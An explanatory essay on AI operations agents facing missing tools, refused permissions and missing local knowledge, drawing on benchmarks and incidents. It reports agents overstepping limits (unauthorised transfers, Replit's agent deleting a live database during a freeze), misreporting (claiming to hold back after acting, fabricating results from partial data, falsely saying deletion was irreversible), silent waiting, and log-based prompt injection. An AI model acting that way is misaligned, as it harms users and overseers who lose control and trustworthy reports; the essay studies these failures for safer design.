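An agent that lacks a tool can ask for help, stop, try a different tool or invent a result. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used test of how well models call functions and whether they abstain when they should. According to EvalScope's *BFCL v3*, the test includes 200 multi-turn tasks with a missing function. As of April 2026, Wizwand's *Function Calling on BFCL Multi-turn V4*, a secondary source that collects scores, lists Qwen3-235B at 58.5 per cent on the ordinary multi-turn tasks and 47.5 per cent on those with a missing function. The much smaller Qwen3-30B drops from 47 to 14 per cent. These success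 rates don't show what the models did when they failed.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also recorded this in *AgentAbstain* (July 2026), a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks involving things like files, bookings and bank transfers. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to proceed with the second. In one of the eight categories, the change removes a tool the task needs, and in another, the tool breaks while the agent is working. An agent passes a pair if it completes the first task and, in the second, holds back from the critical action and explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero.

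The 17 models did best on absent tools among the eight categories, passing 67 per cent of those pairs on average, against 56 per cent for broken tools. The next table shows how often each model correctly held back, excluding tasks it couldn't do even with working tools.

| Model | Held back when a tool was absent | Held back when a tool broke |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 87.1% |
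| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.2% | 46.4% |

Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried each pair once, so small differences mean little. The large differences suggest that recognising an absent tool and reacting properly to a broken one are separate skills. GPT-5.1 was poor at recognising absent tools but very good at reacting to broken ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern.

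Across all eight categories, agents held back and told the user so in 59.9 per cent of the runs where they should have. In 17.8 per cent they held back without explicitly refusing or asking, which could waste minutes during an outage because the user doesn't know that the agent has given up. In 19.7 per cent they went ahead as if nothing were wrong, and in the remaining 2.6 per cent they acted and then claimed to have held back. Liu and colleagues count a question and a refusal as the same success, so their figures don't show how often agents ask.

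They also describe agents that substituted another tool or skipped a step. Opus 4.7 called a different tool instead of the verification tool it was supposed to use. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verifier was missing and then made unauthorised transfers of 500 simulated dollars. Substitution is sensible when the second tool supplies the same evidence, as when an agent reads a log file directly because the log search is down, but it is dangerous when the missing tool was a safety check.

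Small and older models often invent a missing tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, October 2025) tested models on questions that required a tool, such as the current time in a particular village, without supplying any tools. Qwen2.5-7B made up a tool or its output in 34.8 per cent of cases, while the newer and larger Qwen3-32B did so in 5.1 per cent. When given one useless tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, Qwen3-32B misused it or invented a more suitable one in 46.6 per cent of cases. This second condition is closer to the position of an operations agent that lacks the right tool, since such an agent nearly always has some others.

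### When the tool breaks or misleads

A wrong result in the usual format is much easier to overlook than an error message, and two studies from late 2026 measured the difference.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) took 24 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard and inserted one fault into each run. The tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or returned a plausible but wrong value. The six models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs with an explicit error and 58.8 per cent of runs with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of runs where the call had worked, so they probably caught some of the wrong values by luck.

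Noticing that a tool was missing did not make up for losing it. Because agents vary from run to run, Kraishan first checked how often two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state, and found that 63.3 per cent did. After a tool disappeared, only 39.9 per cent of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run. The other three faults made no clear difference to the end state. This is not very reassuring for wrong values, because that fault changed only what the agent read, so the agent could leave the system in the right state and still report something false about it.

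Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) graded the final answers instead in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They used real files, small databases and a local web server to test nine types of fault on 30 tasks. Each task had another route to the answer. Four agents (Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) completed 2,100 runs with a fault. They reached the correct answer in 45.6 per cent of runs, reported failure or gave no result in 37.1 per cent, and stated something wrong or unsupported as fact in 17.3 per cent.

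The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents failed honestly in 78.1 per cent of runs. When a tool returned only part of the data, they stated a false answer in 38.3 per cent of runs. In one run, the agent read half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the true figure was 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication. That seems a harsh word for a correct sum of incomplete data, but the report still misleads its reader.

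To check that the content was responsible, they kept the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Partial data led to false answers in 35.2 per cent of runs, an empty result in about 20 per cent and a refusal in 16 per cent. For the shop, a log search that silently drops half the entries may therefore be more dangerous than one that returns nothing. *AgentCheck* (2026) found the same weakness in five other agent configurations, all of which did worst on stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. When asked for India's current population, three of the five gave an injected figure from the 2011 census.

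Studies have produced conflicting results on whether more reasoning protects an agent from errors. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing down their thoughts before each action, false answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent. But in Kraishan's test, reasoning models detected faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points, and changed their next action more often. Yin and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B to reason before using tools raised its rate of invented tools from 34.8 to 90.2 per cent. After similar training without the reasoning step, the rate was 41.4 per cent. One guess is that a short written check helps while long deliberation makes a model more likely to act, but the experiments used different models and tasks.

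Telling the agent to be careful does little about quiet faults. When Kraishan added an instruction to check every result, detection of wrong values went from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent values, which reduced false answers to 13.7 per cent overall but left those caused by partial data at about 40 per cent. Their monitor, which combined a stronger model with ordinary code, worked better. Among other things, the code checks whether the numbers in an answer appear in the tools' output. The monitor reduced false answers to 10.8 per cent overall, but only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent for partial data, because a sum over half the rows agrees with the rows the agent received.

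The missing information has to come from outside the model. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a note attached to a bad result, describing the fault and listing other tools that could help, raised success on a benchmark called ToolMaze from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) proposes a stricter harness, which withholds results that fail an exact check and warns about results that only look unusual. At the shop, the log search could return the time of the last message it received along with the results. An agent that found no errors would then also see, for example, that the log had received nothing since 14:10.

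### The Facebook outage of 4 October 2021

Human engineers lose their tools too. Facebook (2021) described its worldwide outage in an engineering account published the next day. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. The command took down every connection in the backbone. An audit program should have blocked it but had a bug.

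The damage then spread to the company's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses. These servers could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the announcements that the rest of the internet uses to find them. Facebook's Janardhan, quoted in Communications of the ACM, said the servers "became unreachable even though they were still operational".

Facebook's engineers couldn't enter the data centres remotely because the networks were down, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the internal tools they would normally use to investigate, according to a passage of the company's account quoted on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators. Out-of-band access, a separate way in for such emergencies, was down too. CircleID's *Numerous Lessons We Can Learn From the Facebook Outage and Its Mistakes* (2021) repeats what an employee told NBC News during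 the outage, that there was "no internal tooling" and people were "just sort of standing around". The repair required people on site, and BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance* notes that the company's account also discusses the part played by earlier drills. That account is the company's description of its own failure, which an independent investigation might not support, and it doesn't specify the command or the bug.

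An operations agent running inside that network would have been worse off than the engineers, who could travel to the data centres. The agent would have lost its telemetry and its means of repair, and possibly the connection to its own model, and greater intelligence would not have restored them.

### Repairing Claude without Claude

Anthropic's reliability engineers face an unusually clear case of this problem. When Claude goes down, Palcuie has the "unenviable task" of fixing it without Claude, according to QCon London's programme entry for his March 2026 talk.

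On New Year's Eve, enough of the service still worked for Claude to investigate the errors on Opus 4.5. The lost cache is a more awkward case because the servers fall behind. Unless the company reserved capacity for the agent, its requests would wait in the same queue as customers' requests, and it would get slower as the incident got worse.

The shop has a milder version of the same dependence if its agent runs on the cloud it is meant to repair. An agent might be reachable 99.9 per cent of the year and still be unavailable during every outage of that cloud, so how often it works during the incidents it is meant to handle matters more than its average availability. A second model from another supplier would help if it runs elsewhere, has its own login and can read a copy of the telemetry stored outside the affected system. The shop would also have to test this arrangement by cutting off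 the main system, because an emergency route can fail along with the ordinary one, as Facebook's did.

### Tools that an agent can build for itself

An agent with a general tool, such as one that runs code, can often make the specific tool it lacks. *EviRCA* (2026) describes a line of diagnostic agents that choose which telemetry to inspect and write Python code to inspect it, without being given a function for each question. The OpenRCA agent does this too, though it often leaves some of the available files unread.

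An agent without a dedicated tool can sometimes write code instead, but it has to realise that it can. In one of Roig's tasks, from December 2025, models had to count the customers in a data file and calculate their average age. None of the 29 available tools was made for such files, but two could run Python. Granite 4 Small failed all 30 sampled attempts because it read the file and estimated the answers without running code. On a harder version, it sometimes called a script that didn't exist, or filled a database with a few made-up rows and answered from those. It did better on database questions, for which it had dedicated tools, answering 13 out of 30 correctly. When instructed to look up the database's structure first, it got all 30 right. Granite is a small model that scored 58.5 per cent on the full benchmark, compared with 92.2 for DeepSeek V3.1, so its failure doesn't show how stronger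 models behave.

Even a perfect script leaves *o* unchanged if it only reanalyses data the agent could already read, so it can bring the agent closer to the ceiling but cannot raise it. Raising the ceiling requires code that takes a new measurement. For example, if nobody at the shop recorded the connection count, the agent could write a query that counts the open database connections and run it every ten seconds to watch the number climb. It would have to do so while the fault was active and before anyone restarted the service. The agent still couldn't recover the count at 14:10 or a trace that nobody kept.

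An agent cannot reach a network it has no route to, or replace a disk, by writing code. It also needs somewhere to run its code, and an outage may make that environment unavailable.

A tool written during an incident can also give wrong results without raising an error, and agents are bad at noticing this. Granite's guessed region code was a fault of this kind, in a query it had written itself. One precaution is to test a new query first on something with a known answer. If a log search for the payment service can't find the message announcing the release at 14:02, its failure to find errors at 14:20 isn't evidence that there were none.

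## Missing permissions

An agent that has no tool for undoing a release may be able to write one. In other incidents, a working tool exists, but the system rejects the call because the owners have not given the agent permission to use it there. If the agent then wrote its own tool to undo the release, it would be going against the owners' decision.

A refusal is usually easy to recognise because it comes as an explicit message. Agents in the tests by Kaynar and colleagues mostly reported such refusals honestly. But owners can also withhold permission by hiding the tool. Engineers at LegalZoom, an online legal-services company, hide every tool that changes records from their model and give it a tool for proposing changes instead. A person approves the proposal in the company's chat, and ordinary code applies it. The engineers do this because they don't consider a prompt a security boundary,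 since a model with a write tool could use it whatever the prompt says. A tool hidden on purpose looks the same to the model as one that nobody built, so it helps to tell the model which tools are deliberately missing.

### How owners limit an agent

An agent that uses an engineer's account can do whatever that engineer can. Coding agents often work this way. They run with the user's file permissions and inherit the user's cloud logins and database connections, according to *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, an October 2026 article on the Japanese technology site @IT. An agent with its own account can have fewer rights than any engineer, and the logs show which changes it made.

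Permissions are usually grouped into roles. AWS's DevOps Agent uses one role in the customer's main cloud account and another in each additional account the customer connects. For investigations, AWS recommends roles with only the necessary read permissions.

Read-only access lets an agent query metrics, logs and settings without changing them, but a heavy query can still slow down a live database. The recruiting-software company Metaview gives its agent read-only access to a copy of the database, according to *How we cut engineering triage time by 80% with AI-Powered observability*. Logs can also contain text from strangers. In slides for SREcon, a conference for reliability engineers, Budichenko (2026) warns that an attacker could plant instructions in a log to make an agent that reads it leak secrets. An attacker might also use an agent with write access to damage the system.

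A role is a coarse limit, so many systems also check each action when the agent requests it. In Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, a rule can allow an action, deny it, or make the agent ask first. When an administrator's rule and a user's rule cover the same action, the stricter one applies:

`deny > ask > allow`

In Kiro, if a developer's settings allow rollbacks but the administrator's rule is "ask", the agent has to ask before rolling back. Administrators can use these rules only to restrict access. Kiro also stops the agent from editing the files that hold its own permissions.

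An approval request pauses a single tool call until a person decides. AWS's technical reference *ApprovalAction* shows that each request includes an identifier that ties the person's decision to the paused call.

Once a person has approved an action, the agent needs the right to carry it out, preferably for no longer than the action takes. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested how the DevOps Agent does this, three days after AWS gave it the ability to make changes. The customer first registers an "action role", which sets the most the agent could ever do. The ready-made version is generous. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) permits nearly everything except changes to accounts, identities and credentials. But the agent never works with all those rights at once. For each approved action it receives temporary credentials, limited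 to what both the role and a policy written for that action allow:

`effective rights = rights in the role ∩ rights approved for this action`

The agent can build the second policy only from an AWS-maintained list of operations. It also will not delete resources, even if the role permits deletion and a person has approved it. Users have to delete resources themselves, with their own login.

In the first test, Takayama followed a demonstration script and removed a firewall rule so that an application could no longer reach its database. The agent investigated and proposed a plan that included adding a firewall rule, but the system blocked this operation because it was not on AWS's list of allowed operations. In a second test, the fault was a missing network route. The agent asked for approval, Takayama approved, and the application recovered.

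Many companies also keep emergency accounts, often called break-glass accounts, with broad permissions for when the normal route is too slow or has failed. Using one typically sets off an alarm, and someone later reviews what was done. These accounts exist so that a named person can take responsibility for an exception, and an agent that finds the login has not been given that role.

### A rollback the agent may not perform

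Suppose the web shop's agent has a read-only account. By 14:26, when payments have been failing for seven minutes, it has identified the faulty release and found that rolling back to version 2.30 would free the connections. It requests the rollback, but the system returns "access denied".

The agent could report what it found and ask someone who has permission to do the rollback. It could also wait, retry the request, or look for another way to roll back. To compare these options, suppose a rollback takes three minutes. An engineer at a desk needs two minutes to read the agent's report and start the rollback, while one who has to wake up and log in needs fifteen. An agent that retries does so once a minute for ten minutes before it asks for help. An agent that waits tells nobody, so the rollback starts only when someone happens to look, which is at 14:45 during the day or at 07:00 if the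 same incident happens at night.

| Response at 14:26 (or 02:26) | Payments return by day | Payments return by night | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report and ask | 14:31 | 02:44 | The engineer accepts a bad proposal |
| Retry for ten minutes, then ask | 14:41 | 02:54 | The delay gains nothing, and the failed calls may lock the account |
| Wait silently | 14:48 | 07:03 | Nobody knows that a repair is available |
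| Use another route | 14:29 | 02:29 | A change that the owners did not allow, and may not know about |

Silent waiting, which some agents in the *AgentAbstain* tests resorted to, is the slowest response, and it is easy to mistake for caution.

Retrying makes sense after an error such as "service busy" or "login expired", because a second attempt takes a few seconds and may succeed. An "access denied" error comes from a rule, so retrying will keep failing until somebody changes the rule.

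The option in the last row of the table is the fastest, but it saves only two minutes during the day and exposes the shop to a risk that the agent may not have noticed. In the variant where version 2.31 stores orders in a form that 2.30 cannot read, an engineer who knows this would decline the rollback and restart the payment service instead, to gain some time. An agent that worked around the missing permission and rolled back anyway would leave the shop unable to read its latest orders.

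When the agent is refused permission for an action, it can still call a second engineer if the first doesn't answer, or take a different step that its owners have already allowed, such as putting a notice on the payment page. It should not use some other means to get the result that the refused action would have had.

An agent that asks can also keep working while it waits. In the two or fifteen minutes before the engineer acts, it can read the rest of the changes in version 2.31, which its account has permission to read, and find the new order format itself. It can then correct its proposal before anyone carries it out.

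### Why the agent should comply when it is right

In the basic version of the incident, the agent's diagnosis is correct, the old version reads every order, and the rollback would help without doing any harm. Making customers wait for a person who will agree anyway may seem perverse.

Even an agent that has correctly diagnosed why payments stopped cannot tell from a permission refusal whether a rollback is safe. The system's owners may know things that the telemetry doesn't record. For example, another engineer may be halfway through a repair that a rollback would undo, or the company may have promised an auditor to leave the system alone until Friday.

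The owners also have to set limits before they know which of the agent's conclusions will be right. If the agent ignores a limit whenever it is confident, the limit protects the shop only from actions that the agent already doubts. The serious mistakes are more likely to be ones the agent is confident about. Confidence is a poor guide, since even GPT-5 often named the right cause in *Cloud-OpsBench* without proving it. A report based on a bad guess may sound as confident as one based on a good guess.

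Some refusals are accidents. Someone may have mistyped a rule or forgotten to add the rollback to the agent's role, and obeying a mistake like that helps nobody. But the error message looks the same whether or not the refusal was intended. An agent that suspects a mistake should say so and leave the decision to the person who can fix the rule, since that person can tell whether it was intended.

Owners can also grant a permission by accident, and then the system won't block the agent. The agent may be able to delete the shop's database because nobody thought to prevent it, even though nobody authorised it to do so. The agent's own restraint is then the last protection, and it isn't dependable. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed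 by Reuters.

### Accidents with more access than the task needed

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a "code and action freeze" he had declared. According to @IT, Lemkin had told the agent eleven times not to change anything.

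The freeze was only an instruction to the agent. The agent evidently kept write access to the live database throughout, although it didn't need that access during the freeze. If its access had been read-only, the same bad decision would have produced an error message.

The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that includes database changes. According to Vanlightly, an engineer who writes about software failures, Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and got his data back. Most public information about the case comes from Lemkin's social media posts, though the main events are not in serious dispute.

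What happened at AWS in December 2025 is disputed. Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one region. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make certain changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper put the interruption at 13 hours, according to a Reuters summary carried by the American radio station WIXX. Its article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, also quotes employees who said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of a human operator and gave them the same access.

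In a published reply, Amazon attributed the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said that the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. The company has since required a second engineer to review access to production, the live systems that customers use. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted an environment.

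The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Avižienis and colleagues observed that a failure often has several faults behind it, and this one may have required both an overly broad role and a bad choice by the agent. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But if the press account is correct, the agent's choice to rebuild everything was also a fault, and the role's permissions allowed it. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare-technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have had that much access to production without a colleague's review, "AI or not".

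Two accidents from the summer and autumn of 2026 follow the same pattern, though the evidence for them is thinner. Antipov (2026) reports in a Russian news article, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. In September a developer posted on Reddit about a coding agent that was supposed to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* is based on that post, which has since disappeared. The folder of copies contained 614 links to the live files. While clearing the folder, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes.

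In both stories the agent seems to have misunderstood where it was working. Permissions can't prevent that mistake, but an account that could write only to the test database, or only to the copies, would have stopped the agent from changing anything outside its task.

### Where teams draw the line

Amazon's Kiro team also uses an agent for its own incidents, and describes a much tighter arrangement. The team runs the service that carries users' requests to the models behind Kiro. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) recounts an alarm that went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning because answers were stalling halfway. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had narrowed the possible causes to a bug or a problem with scaling capacity, and linked each claim to the query behind it. The on-call engineer then had to choose between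 escalating to another team and dealing with the bug.

The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, so it cannot use them to repair anything in production. It does post its findings on tickets, correct documentation that misled it, and draft new playbooks, which engineers review. The engineer decides what to do about an incident.

Such an agent can diagnose a lot with read-only access. A week before that Sunday, an alarm on another model had looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5 per cent of the errors came from two of the server groups that handle the traffic. It used read-only credentials to check the remaining explanation, uneven quotas, and the check exposed a hidden bug in a system the service depends on.

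Somarouthu reports that 96.9 per cent of the agent's tool calls are reads, and argues that the team can put the rest behind checks. At that rate, the checks would seldom interrupt an investigation. The figure is a much weaker guide to how often an incident needs a change, partly because an agent with read-only accounts will mostly read. In the web shop, six reads led up to one rollback, and only the rollback helped a customer.

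Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs, a firm that advises companies on incidents, argues for read-only access on principle. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, a question-and-answer session that Salter (2026) edited for publication in August, she says she first considered an exception for trivial, low-risk cases. She decided against it because write access strong enough to be useful would probably also be dangerous. She adds that incidents are already confusing, and responders should not also have to untangle a strange decision that a machine carried out at high speed.

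Her second point is hard to rebut. After an unexpected change during an incident, people can no longer tell which symptoms belong to the original fault. Her first point seems too sweeping, because the danger depends on the action. Restarting one of ten identical copies of a program can end some incidents and rarely does lasting harm, whereas restoring a database from last night's backup erases a day's orders.

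Other teams let their agents write code but not release it. At LaunchDarkly, which sells software for switching features on and off, one agent investigates alerts and writes a repair plan. A second agent rechecks the evidence and either approves the plan, which leads to a proposed code change, or hands it to a person. Metaview's agent also drafts fixes, and for many bugs a person only has to click "merge". This approach suits faults in code but is less useful when the shop is down and needs its old version back within three minutes.

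AWS recommends sorting actions into three tiers. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone, carries out medium-risk ones while keeping an operator informed, and needs explicit approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. A gateway outside the agent enforces the tiers, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model's memory. At the shop, restarting one copy of the payment service could belong to the first tier. A rollback could belong to the second if an automatic check has confirmed that the old version reads current orders, and to the third if nobody has checked. The DevOps Agent is stricter and asks for approval before every change.

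### What the wait costs

If the agent cannot act, the outage continues until someone who can arrives. In the night version of the shop's incident, the agent has the answer at 02:26, but customers cannot pay until 02:44. For fifteen of those eighteen minutes, the agent is only waiting for a person who can act.

Companies that sell autonomous agents promote their ability to act without human approval. Itiel Shwartz, a co-founder of Komodor, says in TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding* that its product can resolve about 30 per cent of cases alone and only notify a person. He has a commercial interest in the figure, and it comes without a description of the cases. But many incidents do end with a restart or a rollback, and it is reasonable to question whether an engineer should be woken to do either.

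Repairs can also get faster while people keep control of critical actions. Krafton, the company behind the game PUBG: Battlegrounds, lets AI tools assist its engineers but not take critical actions, because a wrong one may be hard to reverse. Its average time to repair an incident still fell from 53.5 to 10.3 minutes, and its average time to detect one fell from 8.8 to 1.6 minutes, according to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*. Some incidents may still have taken much longer than the average. Junghun Kim, the engineer who presented these figures in June 2026, credited the company's response process and not "AI magic".

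Owners can estimate when it is worth granting a right in advance. Let *d* be the minutes saved if the agent acts without waiting, *C* the extra minutes of disruption if the action turns out to be harmful, and *p* the chance that it is harmful. Assume that an engineer, if asked, would always spot the danger. Acting alone then saves *d* minutes with probability 1 − *p* and costs *C* minutes with probability *p*, so it pays on average if

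`p < d / (d + C)`

Suppose that a bad rollback at the shop means four hours of sorting out unreadable orders, so *C* is 240. At night, when *d* is 15, letting the agent roll back alone is worthwhile if fewer than 5.9 per cent of its rollbacks would be harmful. During the day, when *d* is 2, the limit is 0.8 per cent. It can therefore make sense to give the agent this permission only at night. For deleting a database, *C* is so large that hardly any wait justifies letting the agent act alone.

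The assumption about the engineer is optimistic. According to @IT, people approve 97 per cent of the permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If they mistakenly approve some harmful requests, asking protects the shop less than the formula implies.

The owners should make this calculation beforehand, rather than leaving the agent to make it at 02:26 as a reason to ignore a refusal. They can also lower *p*, for instance by allowing rollbacks only to a version that has passed a test with current orders. Whoever writes the test has to know that the order format can change between versions, and a general model's training contains no information about whether it did at this shop.

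## Not knowing the particular system

Suppose the web shop keeps a standby copy of its payment database. One evening the main database fails, and the agent, which has every tool and permission it needs, proposes switching to the standby. Most textbooks would recommend that, and the configuration shows that the standby is running and receiving data. But nobody has ever tested the switch. A test would have taken the shop offline for an hour, so the sales director refused to allow one before Christmas, and the engineer who had asked for the test left in March.

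Models learn general skills in training, such as how to switch databases or how Kubernetes restarts a crashed program, because thousands of public documents explain them. The story of the untested standby is local knowledge that only a few people at the shop remember, so a stronger model would know no more about the sales director, even if it knew more about switching databases.

Missing local knowledge can spoil a diagnosis as well as a repair. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent doing root cause analysis (RCA) on slow responses in a telecom system at about 02:15. The agent found the right period but blamed a network-error counter on one machine because it had jumped the furthest. On that system, the counter is always noisy under load. The real cause was an overloaded processor in one container, a packaged program that normally uses almost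 no processing time, but the rise in its processor use looked small beside the counter's jump.

### What engineers rarely write down

An agent can read a company's code and settings in minutes, but some of the facts it needs are not in them.

| Local fact | Why reading the code does not reveal it |
|---|---|
| An error counter jumps whenever the system is busy | The code defines the counter but does not contain its usual values |
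| Another team runs heavy jobs on the same database | Those jobs are in the other team's code |
| The standby has never taken over | The configuration describes the standby, and a test that never happened leaves no trace |
| Someone changed a setting by hand last week | The files describe the intended system, which no longer matches the live one |
| The team tried this repair in 2022 and took down a whole region | The code contains the solution the team kept, and seldom the reason for rejecting another |

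The engineer writing for the CNCF, who gives the example of the failed 2022 repair, says that only a handful of senior engineers have such knowledge and that they tend to be gone within two years. The consultancy Great Circle (2026) points out that engineers acquire it through the routine work of deploying, tuning and scaling, which AI tools are now taking over. If so, a company that automates this work will gradually have fewer people who can give the agent the information it lacks.

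An agent can also fail to use a local fact that is available to it. In *Five Corrections*, Costa describes asking an agent how his application's database should handle simultaneous transactions. The agent analysed 30 days of connection counts, but these covered a whole group of databases that his application shares with other services. It also did not check whether other figures mixed live and test systems, and it overlooked the programs that run the heaviest jobs. Costa thinks it could have inferred all of this from the code and the project's instruction file. He also says the agent saved him days of work and its recommendation was right once he had corrected it. This is one developer's account of a planning task, but it suggests putting warnings where the agent will need them. An "includes other services" label on the connection count is harder to overlook than a sentence in a file the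 agent read an hour earlier.

### Ways to supply the missing facts

A runbook gives the agent the symptoms of a known incident, the checks to make and the action to take. It helps when incidents repeat, and many do. Huang and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which 36.2 per cent of incidents with a written guide occurred at least twice. They also cite figures from Microsoft, published in 2022, in which the average time to mitigate a serious incident fell from about 18 hours to 13 when the right guide was attached, although incidents with a suitable guide may also be easier.

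A runbook becomes outdated when the system changes and nobody revises the text. The shop's runbook might recommend going back one version whenever payments fail after a release, which was good advice until version 2.31 changed the order format. The CNCF's engineer reports hearing at a meeting of experienced colleagues that a stale runbook is arguably worse than none, because it can lead people to take the wrong action with confidence.

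Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md suit short facts that matter in nearly every task, since the harness loads them each time the agent starts. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested these files on programming tasks with four agents running models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average on 138 tasks from 12 little-known projects, and agent-generated files lowered it slightly, but both differences could be chance. Costs rose by more than 20 per cent because the agents followed the files and did more testing and exploring. General descriptions of the project didn't help, and the researchers recommend including only requirements that the agent would not find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. The files may help more in incidents than in programming tasks, since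 less of what an agent needs during an incident is in the code.

Records of past incidents contain details that a runbook's author might not think to include. Huang and colleagues describe an engineer at a large cloud company who saw database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database had not helped. The cause was a container whose processor use had risen from 1.6 to 98 per cent. The engineer recorded how the fault had spread and that session counts are unreliable under load. Six days later, another service raised an alert, and the engineer went straight to the faulty container. But Wang and colleagues warn that a record can mislead when two incidents only look alike.

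A service map lists the components and which ones call which, so the agent can trace a symptom back towards its source. alienchow.dev's *AI Hot Takes From A Platform Engineer / SRE* (2026) argues that the map, documentation and playbooks must always be up to date, and that any drift turns the agent into "a clown". That seems exaggerated, since an old map is still right about most services, but the agent can't tell which connections have changed. Building the map automatically from traces keeps it current, but it then contains only calls made during recording, so it would omit a backup route that the shop uses once a year.

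Change logs stay up to date better than runbooks because the system adds each entry when the change happens. The software company Mergify keeps its code and full history where Claude can search them, and says that Claude can find a suspicious change made days before a customer's trouble began. A log misses changes made by hand or by an outside supplier. Something has also nearly always changed recently, like the shop's banner at 14:15, so the log will contain a change that looks suspicious for almost every incident.

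### Anthropic's on-call agent for its build system

Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an undated article that was online by September 2026, shows how the company's continuous integration (CI) team combines these methods. CI automatically builds and tests each change to the company's code. Sachin Malhotra, the engineer who wrote the article, built the agent on Claude Tag, which puts Claude into a company's Slack channels. The article describes Anthropic's own product and ends by inviting readers to buy it.

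The agent has its own account and reads metrics, logs, code, Kubernetes data and the incident channels. When an incident opens, one agent coordinates several others, each investigating a different dependency or data source. Their instructions are text files that the team edits and reviews like code. One 617-line file covers a single class of fault that the team calls "shadow divergence", and sets out every step Malhotra takes in a typical investigation. He worked through a real incident with Claude, one exchange at a time, and then had Claude turn the experience into the file, rather than writing it from memory.

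Another file, lessons.md, lists resolved incidents, with the cause, the repair and anything worth remembering about each. Claude adds to it automatically and reads it at the start of every investigation. If a pattern recurs often enough, the team moves it into the investigation instructions. One entry comes from a mistake by Malhotra, who drew a conclusion from a settings file before looking at the metrics. The lesson recorded there is to query the data before theorising.

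Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and in the fastest cases it names the root cause within four minutes. At ten one evening, a colleague told Malhotra that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude traced the problem to a feature flag (a switch that turns a function on or off) that someone had turned on that morning, and found that it was safe to turn off. Malhotra asked the colleague to turn it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the fix had worked.

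People still make many of the changes themselves. They review, merge and release the fixes Claude writes, and carry out its advice on adding capacity. The exception is a separate agent that uses Malhotra's permissions to turn new features on or off gradually while watching for trouble. People also correct Claude's hypotheses, because it "doesn't always get it right the first time".

The article doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of first analyses that were correct, so the 14 minutes measure only speed. The 617-line file also took an expert's time during a real incident and covers one class of fault.

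### A procedure that never reads the logs

Several research teams have gone further and built expert procedures into the harness itself, so that the program decides which evidence the model reads and when. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (October 2026), Bi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this works better than letting the model decide. Their benchmark, RCAtlas, contains 90 cases from eight public datasets. They screened 542 cases for problems such as contradictory labels or missing evidence, found 348 usable, and chose the 90 to cover many systems and types of fault. Each method received the period of the incident, an earlier period for comparison, the telemetry, and a list of components and their connections, and had to name the component where the fault began.

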